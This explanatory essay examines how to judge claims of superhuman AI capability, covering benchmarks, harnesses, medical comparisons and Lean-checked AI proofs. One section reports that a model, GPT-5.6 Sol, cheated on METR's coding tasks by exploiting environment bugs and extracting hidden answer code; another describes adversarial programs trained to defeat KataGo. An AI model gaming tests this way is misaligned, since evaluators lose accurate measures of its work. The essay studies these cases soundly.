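# Impressive AI performance as evidence of authority, and how to judge claims of superhuman capability

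## What is inferred from an impressive result

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow (Metz, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, 2026). In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, the mathematician and Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers guessed that such a model "will be capable of doing lots of other things". People can easily go further and conclude that a system that succeeds where experts failed should also be believed, and perhaps obeyed, on medicine, economics or policy.

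Gowers spoke only of capability, but some people infer more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants reported that "the model must know something I don't".

Machines have outdone people at hard tasks for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess and DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol at Go, and computers now win such games every time, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. A chess program only plays chess, so people rarely had to decide whether to believe it about anything else. They face that decision daily with language models, which prove theorems and also answer questions about tax, illness and politics.

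The step from "it did this" to "trust it" looks like one inference. It takes in eight claims:

1. The result is real.
2. The system produced it.
3. The system has the capability that the result seems to show.
4. The system is reliable across the domain.
5. The system has insight into the domain.
6. The system's word is a reason to believe.
7. The system has a right to decide.
8. The system's makers, the people and companies that build and train it, deserve trust.

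Each of these can hold while the next one fails, and mostly it takes nothing more exotic than a calculator to see it.

### Where the chain can break

Sometimes the impressive result isn't real. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged it "incorrect, or at best far from complete". Atiyah's record was a good reason to read the proof, but not to accept it. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the same conjecture in November 2026, nobody had to rely on reputation. It was a *formalisation*, a mathematical proof written in code that a program such as Lean can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib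 communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An impressive result can be genuine but partly or wholly someone else's work. A club player with a chess engine on the phone in his pocket can win real games because the engine chooses the moves. With AI systems, the hidden help tends to be human. Metz reports that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the teams of AI agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the work to the right analogy before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In both cases, a model and some very able people succeeded together, so someone who later asks the model alone about something else is consulting only part of what produced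 the result.

If the system did produce the result unaided, that is a fact about its *performance*, which is what it did on given tasks under given conditions. Its *capability* is what it can do across a range of tasks. Nobody observes capability directly, so people infer it from performance, and the inference can be wrong. A trivial example is a calculator with its display stuck on 4, which gives the right answer to 2 + 2 but cannot add. Less trivially, the answers may have been in a model's training data, or its makers may have run it a thousand times and published the one success.

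*Reliability* is how often a system is right in a stated domain, including on unusual cases. A working scientific calculator has the capability to add, yet many of them return 0 for 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰, because they carry too few digits to keep the 1. Lack and colleagues give a medical example. A model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly on rarer diseases, on atypical cases or on scans from other groups of patients, and a user who expects otherwise commits what they call the fallacy of composition, reading broad competence into a narrow success. (They argue for this; they did not run an experiment.)

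Finding proofs and judging when they will arrive are different tasks, even though both loosely belong to mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked the chance of such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This may not have been the version that worked on the proof, which was an internal one according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and one missed forecast is weak evidence about any forecaster. The difference between tasks is greater outside mathematics. A column in Mint, *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis*, argues that a system that can deal with Riemann could not forecast the economy with precision, because firms and households change their behaviour once they hear the forecast, while prime numbers stay the same when studied.

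A system that is reliable throughout its domain may still lack *insight*, a grasp of why something is so that carries over to new questions. A calculator multiplies four-digit numbers correctly without understanding why the order of the factors makes no difference. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that a valid proof may give its readers no insight into why the theorem is true, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) made that complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof. However, a proof can fail to give readers insight even if the system that produced it had some, and it can give them insight even if the system had none.

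A skilled forger understands pigments, canvas and a master's brushwork better than most curators do, but his assurance that a painting is genuine gives you no reason to believe it. A source's knowledge gives you reason to believe what it tells you only if what it tells you depends in the right way on what it knows.

Philosophers call a source an *epistemic authority* if it is so much better placed than you in a domain that its word gives you special reason to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses a more exact definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Under this definition, A is an epistemic authority for a person S in a domain, at a given time and relative to a goal such as gaining true beliefs, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal, and A is able to help because A is in a substantially better position than S. The forger meets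 the condition about position but not the one about being prepared to help. The definition is also relative to a person, so a second-year medical student can be an epistemic authority on blood pressure for her grandfather without being one for anyone at her hospital. An expert, as Lange uses the word, must instead surpass most people in the community.

Lack and colleagues say that people do not usually treat a calculator as an authority in this sense, because it has no expertise, judgement or responsibility; people trust its design and calibration. They later allow that many people do grant it authority for calculations. The label matters less than the fact that the calculator's display is an excellent reason to believe that 17 × 23 = 391, even though the calculator has no insight. So although the eight claims are in the order in which people tend to move through them, a later claim does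 not always depend on the one before it.

*Deference* is adopting a source's judgement because it is that source's judgement. People disagree about how far it should go. On the *preemption* view, an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, while on the *total evidence* view, you should weigh the verdict together with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is close to the most extreme form, since it holds that people should defer to a superintelligence wherever feasible.

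The points above concern belief, whereas *practical authority* is a standing to direct what others do, so that they have reason to comply. A chess engine is *superhuman*, meaning better than a stated group of people on stated tasks, with stated resources and scoring, and its evaluation is the best reason anyone could have to believe that a knight sacrifice loses. The player may still sacrifice the knight, because it is her game and she may prefer an interesting defeat. Being right gives the engine no right to decide how she plays. A traffic officer, by contrast, has a right to direct the drivers at a junction without needing to know more about driving than they do.

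A reliable result doesn't show that its makers behave well. Tournament rules may let an electronic clock settle which player has run out of time, and the players accept its reading without inferring that the manufacturer treats its suppliers fairly. The Jakarta Post's *The Millennium Prize proof shows why AI governance can't wait* (2026) makes the same distinction about OpenAI: anyone can run the check on the Navier–Stokes proof without trusting the company, but the company's conduct towards two mathematicians who were working on a related problem remains in dispute.

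This chain of inference still has some value. People often judge each other correctly this way, because many human skills rest on general capacities, so someone who is good at one hard thing is more likely than average to be good at another. Lack and colleagues accept this about people but doubt that it applies to models. Others expect models' abilities to carry over a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. That plausibly includes most of programming, but does not obviously include questions such as whether a tax is fair.

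The more reasonable complaint is that the doubts add up. If, for illustration, each of the eight claims is 90% likely given the ones before it, someone who finds every step convincing should still give the whole chain a probability of only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

### How evidence separates rival explanations

How much should an impressive result move anyone along this chain? That depends on what else could have brought the result about. The useful quantity is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if a rival is. It enters through a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

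odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence should reflect the *base rate*, which is how common the property is in the relevant group.

In this invented example, a model solves 19 of 20 hard problems. It may have the skill to solve such problems, it may lack the skill but have seen the answers in its training data, or it may have had neither advantage and been lucky. The second column of the table gives the probability of each explanation before the test, and the third gives the chance of such a score if that explanation is true. The fourth column is the product of the two. Dividing each product by the column's sum, 0.453, gives the probability of each explanation after the test.

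| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of such a score | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | about 0.79 |
| Leaked answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | about 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | about 0.01 |

The score nearly rules out "neither", since it is 60 times as probable on skill as on luck. The probability of skill rises from 0.6 to 0.79, but the probability of a leak doubles. Someone who looks only at the top row will miss the second change and may feel that the test has settled the matter. The score is only two thirds as probable on skill as on a leak (0.6 / 0.9), so the odds of skill against a leak fall from 6:1 to 4:1. A model that has seen the answers should get nearly everything right, whereas a skilled one will often miss a few hard problems, so a perfect score might have favoured a leak even more.

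It is easy to confuse how impressive a result is with how well it distinguishes between explanations. A result is impressive when an ordinary system would hardly ever produce it. It distinguishes between explanations when it is more probable under one than another, and a very impressive result can do little to distinguish between them.

Suppose the same model takes a second test of 20 equally hard problems, written after its training ended, and again solves 19. If the model has the skill, the chance of this score is 0.6, as before. If its first score came from leaked answers, the chance drops to 0.01, because those answers don't help with the new problems. The likelihood ratio is 60, so the odds of skill against leak rise from 4:1 to 240:1. Nearly all the evidence for skill over a leak comes from the second test, even though the two scores are the same.

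The starting probabilities matter too. A more suspicious observer might begin with 0.3 for skill, 0.4 for a leak and 0.3 for neither. After the first test she should think a leak about twice as likely as skill, although she has seen the same 19 correct answers as everyone else. Arguing with her about how hard the problems were will not help much, but the second test will raise her odds of skill over a leak from 1:2 to 30:1.

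Claims about AI systems vary widely in how well they rule out other explanations. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies in which AI had supposedly outperformed clinicians, and only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim. In the rest, an unfair comparison could have produced the same reported result. The Riemann proof is better at ruling out one alternative explanation. As Yudkowsky notes in the same passage, a sceptic could reasonably ask of earlier proofs whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had for years named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, and the sceptic's explanation gave no particular reason to expect AI to solve that one.

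Proving a hard theorem counts in favour of broad mathematical capability, but it is little evidence for the later claims in the chain, such as that the system is sound on medicine. A system that is excellent at mathematics would have found the proof whether it was sound on medicine or careless about it, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1, however hard the theorem.

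## What "superhuman" means

By 2023, the best language systems scored above people on several standard tests of English comprehension, and many researchers were calling them superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU means natural language understanding), examined where the human scores came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But on almost every task, the systems took the whole test while people answered only a sample of the questions, 3% of them on one task. On another task, where the best system led by almost five points, the human score came from crowdworkers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On a third, the answer key accepted "mass of the object" but rejected "the object's mass" as an answer to the same question, so anyone who judged both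 the same way lost a mark.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported neither the claims of superhuman ability nor the opposite claim, that people were still better. Those systems are long out of date, but people still make claims of superhuman ability without stating the conditions. The claim that horses are faster than people has the same problem, because it is true over a mile but can be false over a long course on a hot day.

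A claim of superhuman ability is complete once it fixes five things:

1. which people the system beats (the median person, experts, the best individual or a team)
2. on which tasks
3. with which resources (time, tools, number of attempts and money)
4. under which scoring rule
5. on average or in the worst case

The same system can count as superhuman or not, depending on which people it is compared with, which tasks are considered and which cases are counted. When these aren't specified, readers can easily assume that "superhuman" means better than the best people at every task and in every case.

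### Which people

When Deep Blue played Kasparov, "better than people" meant better than the world champion, but in language tests it has often meant better than some crowdworkers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more careful *human baseline*, the human score that a system has to beat. It would come from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the system with the same instructions and tools. This baseline would help measure how close a system has come to ordinary human ability, but it wouldn't help someone choose between a system and a specialist. The median adult cannot read a chest scan, so a system could beat the baseline and still be worse than a radiologist.

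The choice of comparison group can change whether a program looks superhuman. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* (2025) pools studies of programs that diagnose oral cancer. In one of its analyses, the programs caught about 10 percentage points more of the cancers than postgraduate medical students did, and were about as good at recognising harmless lesions. Compared with experts, they caught only about 2 points more of the cancers and were 4 points worse at recognising harmless lesions. So these programs look superhuman beside students and roughly level with experts, although the evidence is of low certainty and none of the studies had a low risk of bias.

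A group of people can also beat each of its members. Most of SuperGLUE's human scores came from a majority vote among several workers, but the score on one task was a plain average of individuals. Suppose that five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has the probability

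10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

A system that is right 90% of the time beats every one of these people and loses to the five together. (Real people tend to slip on the same questions, so voting usually gains them less than this.)

Readers can only judge such a comparison if they know who took part. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why.

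### Which tasks

A test contains a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but it is usually named after a much broader ability, such as "reading comprehension". *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A vocabulary test in very small print has poor construct validity because it partly measures eyesight.

Declerck and colleagues describe a clear failure of this kind. In tests of natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a second sentence, and must decide whether the second sentence follows from the premise. Several research groups found that some models did surprisingly well without seeing the premise, so those models cannot have inferred anything from it. The crowdworkers who wrote the test often created contradictions by adding a negation, so a model could guess the answer from a single word.

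The researchers found this out by removing something the ability requires and checking whether the score collapsed. Anyone can try this on other tests, though it won't catch every problem. Declerck and colleagues also complain that benchmark designers choose tasks a computer can mark, which leaves out whole areas of language use. A system can have every ability such a test covers and still lack much of what people mean by knowing a language.

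Leaked questions and answers, known as *contamination*, do similar damage. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, an early language model, answered general-knowledge questions. It scored 76% on leaked items but below 2% on items for which training had included neither the question nor the answer. On a test with equal numbers of each, BART would score about 39%, which would match its performance on neither kind and mainly reflect how much of the test had leaked.

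Keeping the test secret gives only limited protection. If many teams try many variants of their systems on the same test and publish only the best results, some of the published scores will be high partly by luck. New questions protect better. A formalised proof of an open problem is safer still in this respect, because no one had an answer to leak.

### Which resources

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model has two correct scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

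ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A player, human or machine, has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, measures both whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

A language model needs a *harness* to play, the software that shows it the game, sends back its moves and determines what it retains from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The 62.7% came from the "max" reasoning setting and the 99.9% from the lower "high" setting, but that difference explains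 little of the gap, because the model still scored 98.6% with the adapter at "max". The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

It is a little like examining someone who forgets their working after each question and may keep only a page of notes, then examining them again with their memory intact. The second figure shows what Astra can do as OpenAI designed it, but comparing models from different companies requires the same harness for all of them, so ARC Prize now reports both. The most widely shared comparison, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, set Astra's 99.9% from the adapter beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

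ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". "Superhuman" would also be fair, but only relative to the median finisher. The result doesn't mean that Astra beat the best of the 500. But the baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because it leaves out those who failed. If ten people try a level and six give up, the median is taken from the four who finished.

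Whether the human or the AI played more cheaply depends on how the human's effort is priced. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated the electricity needed to power a brain for that long, which would cost about 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in that harness as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

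### How success is scored

An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR measures how often a model completes each task and calculates the time horizon from the results. For example, a model that completes nine in ten half-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and almost no day-long tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

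A model's time horizon is measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as how long the model can keep running. A long horizon also does not show by itself that a model is better than people, because a model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that a person is expected to finish in four hours.

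METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

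| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust, and they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as asked, which is what most employers would care about. But it may underestimate capability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the work passes the automatic check.

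Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the result will be too high. Discarding them also left METR without any data on several of the most informative long tasks, which contributed to the huge confidence interval.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That approach is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the conclusion is less independent than one from a clean test would have been.

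### Average and worst case

A benchmark score is an average over the test cases, so a system can score very well and still fail badly on particular cases. An opponent who can choose the cases will look for the ones where it fails.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. It played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

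The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all of its 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

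The new adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At a million steps per move, the adversary still won 82%. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the four cannot be ranked by strength. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from its game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

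KataGo can still be superhuman despite this weakness. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A player who wants her own games analysed can rely on its average strength. The contest was also unequal, because the copy of KataGo could not learn from its defeats. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would presumably stop falling for it, and nobody can train against a frozen copy of a human champion. But the attack does refute the assumption that a program so far above human level must avoid mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

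KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against a defended version from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own method, which had by then run for much longer. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The second defence was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of its games when the program searched 512 steps per move.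 For the third, the researchers replaced the type of neural network inside KataGo, and the ring trick worked on that version too.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, attacks would require too much computation to be practical. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the KataGo exploits among the known imperfections of superhuman programs, but it cited the earlier attacks without testing them on newer networks.

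### AI against clinicians

Medicine shows what can go wrong when several of the five points are weak at once. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the systematic review that Lack and colleagues cite, covers 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared programs with clinicians at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers reported that AI was at least comparable to the clinicians. But the median number of human experts per study was four. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of reusing old records, and only six of those took place in a real clinical setting.

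Lack and colleagues' claim that only a tiny fraction of the studies were sound fits the six or nine just mentioned, but it is too strong as a summary of the review. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies as having a high risk of bias, but not the other 23. And the result of a study with a high risk of bias may still be true.

One system in the review, which assessed children for cataracts and recommended treatment, became less accurate when the conditions changed. In a non-randomised test, it was right about the diagnosis in 98% of cases and about the treatment in 93%. In a randomised trial with 350 patients at eye clinics, it was right in 87% and 71%, while senior consultants were right in 99% and 97%. The system took 2.8 minutes to reach a diagnosis and the consultants took 8.5, so it was superhuman in speed but not in accuracy.

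Newer reviews find better but still limited evidence. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025) covers cancer models that researchers had tested on data from outside the original study. It counts an average of 12 clinicians per model, ranging from 1 to 109. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) includes only six studies. It reports that AI generally matched or beat clinicians in controlled settings but that its results on outside data varied. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (2026) found ten studies of AI systems used in ordinary practice. Six were randomised trials, and the reviewers had some concerns about bias in every one.

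Even good data may not settle who is better. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (2026) compares programs with 13 clinicians at detecting a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The programs had a *sensitivity* of 0.93, which means that they caught 93% of the real cases, against 0.79 for the clinicians. Their *specificity*, the share of unaffected patients whom they correctly cleared, was 0.89, against 0.92. (The confidence intervals overlap on both measures.) If these figures are exactly right, the errors among 10,000 patients depend on how common the condition is in the group:

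| Share of patients with a tear | Reader | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Programs | 210 | 770 | 980 |
| 30% | Clinicians | 630 | 560 | 1,190 |
| 5% | Programs | 35 | 1,045 | 1,080 |
| 5% | Clinicians | 105 | 760 | 865 |

The programs make fewer errors than the clinicians in the first group and more in the second, although neither has changed. The comparison also depends on counting all errors equally, which is questionable here because missing a torn artery is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. With enough weight on missed cases, the programs do better than the clinicians in both groups.

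### When a low score hides ability

The opposite mistake is to take a poor score as proof that a system lacks an ability. A good chemist may fail a chemistry exam written in a language she reads badly, and AI systems can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. Someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that the model could not learn unfamiliar games.

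Low scores have often led people to underestimate what AI would soon do. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues left mathematical word problems out of their study because the best systems solved only 54.2% of them, while people solved 87%. Three years later, AI models were contributing to proofs of famous open problems. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that even successful systems would need many more actions than people do, but Astra needed fewer. In the Standard harness, Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, scored 7.8%, and Astra, which appeared that September, scored 62.7%.

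Any failure can be blamed on the format, so that explanation should be tested by changing the format, keeping the problems as hard as before, and seeing whether the score recovers. Astra's score recovered when the adapter let it keep its reasoning from turn to turn, and the adapter gave it no information about how to win the games. The format doesn't explain KataGo's losses in the same way. Wang and colleagues let the program search ten million steps per move, more than 2,000 times what it needs to outplay the best people, and it still lost 36 of 50 games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

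## How to check a result that no one can fully follow

A game of Go has a winner and a benchmark has an answer key, but an open problem comes with neither. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also 17 million lines long, so nobody is going to read all of it closely. Mathematicians still had good grounds for accepting it a day after its release. Those grounds covered only some of what people wanted to know, and it helps to ask four questions about any claimed breakthrough:

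1. Is it correct?
2. Is it new?
3. Who or what produced it?
4. Does anyone understand it?

Suppose a schoolboy copies out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is correct, so a teacher who checks only the logic will give him full marks, even though the proof isn't new, he didn't come up with it, and he may not understand it.

### What a Lean check establishes

People used to be able to check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who could certify it also understood it, at least line by line. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that software such as Lean separates the two. A check goes roughly like this:

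1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in code. Terms such as "prime" get their meaning from definitions that are also in code, usually in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in code.
3. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, goes through the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.
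4. Someone lists the axioms that the proof used and makes sure that it skipped nothing.
5. Someone who knows the subject reads the statement and decides whether it is the theorem that people care about.

The fourth step guards against simple tricks. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that whoever writes the file can add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean accept the gap. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. But Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, so outsiders can easily catch these tricks.

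If the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof and has no relevant bug, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This holds whether the proof came from a Fields Medallist, a crank or a language model that made many mistakes before finding it.

A person still has to do the fifth step, and mistakes there are easy to miss because nothing in the code looks broken. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no customer can go overdrawn. A programmer declares deposits and withdrawals to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and proves in Lean that deposits minus withdrawals is never negative. The proof is valid, but only because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0 (2 − 3 is 0), so it doesn't rule out overdrafts.

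A Lean check also doesn't establish whether the result is new, who found it, or whether an accompanying paper in ordinary prose is correct. All three came into question in the autumn of 2026.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, and linked to a prose proof and a Lean version. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 AI agents first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more hours writing the result in Lean.

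In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows this, though it may sound like a way of dodging the question. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the problem text offers four routes to the prize, and the two that end in a blowup permit an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money.

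The dispute was about credit. The night before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released AI-assisted blowup results for related equations, including the Euler equations with an outside force. In a post that day, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained their approach, which builds a solution in layers. A mathematician adds a small, rapidly varying correction to an existing flow, the slower part of the flow amplifies the correction until it dominates, and then the mathematician adds the next one. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach before either team used it.

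Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had any influence (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to theirs. Buckmaster also asked about drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that nobody there, human or AI, had seen the work before its release, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from his prompts, including through training.

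A rumour, a method or drafts could have passed between the teams. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, OpenAI agrees that it started on 1 September after hearing rumours of solved problems, and it later traced the rumours to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Even a vague rumour helps, because it suggests where to use a great deal of computing power. Knowing the method would help more, and seeing the drafts would help most. Running the Lean code again cannot show which of these happened, because the code would pass in every case. Logs and training records might, but so far the main evidence for OpenAI's account is the company's own investigation.

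A month later, a different problem emerged. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's prose proof with its Lean code and found that they did not match. They begin with a much simpler example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is actually 1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and someone who saw only the acceptance might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

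This can happen because an AI system typically starts from a prose proof, writes a version in Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The final test is whether the code proves the theorem, so code that does this passes even if it departs from the prose. If the prose contains a serious error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma concerns an operation that turns one function into another. To bound the output and its first *m* derivatives, the lemma requires control of the input's first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest result in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure from the one in the paper, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues also asked Astra about both passages, and its answers matched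 their view. This adds little evidence, because they had told it that they suspected a mistranslation. However, the study includes the competing formulas, so anyone with the training can compare them.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is well supported, but the paper's lemmas still need ordinary refereeing. A mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with *m* + 4 derivatives can rely only on the prose argument.

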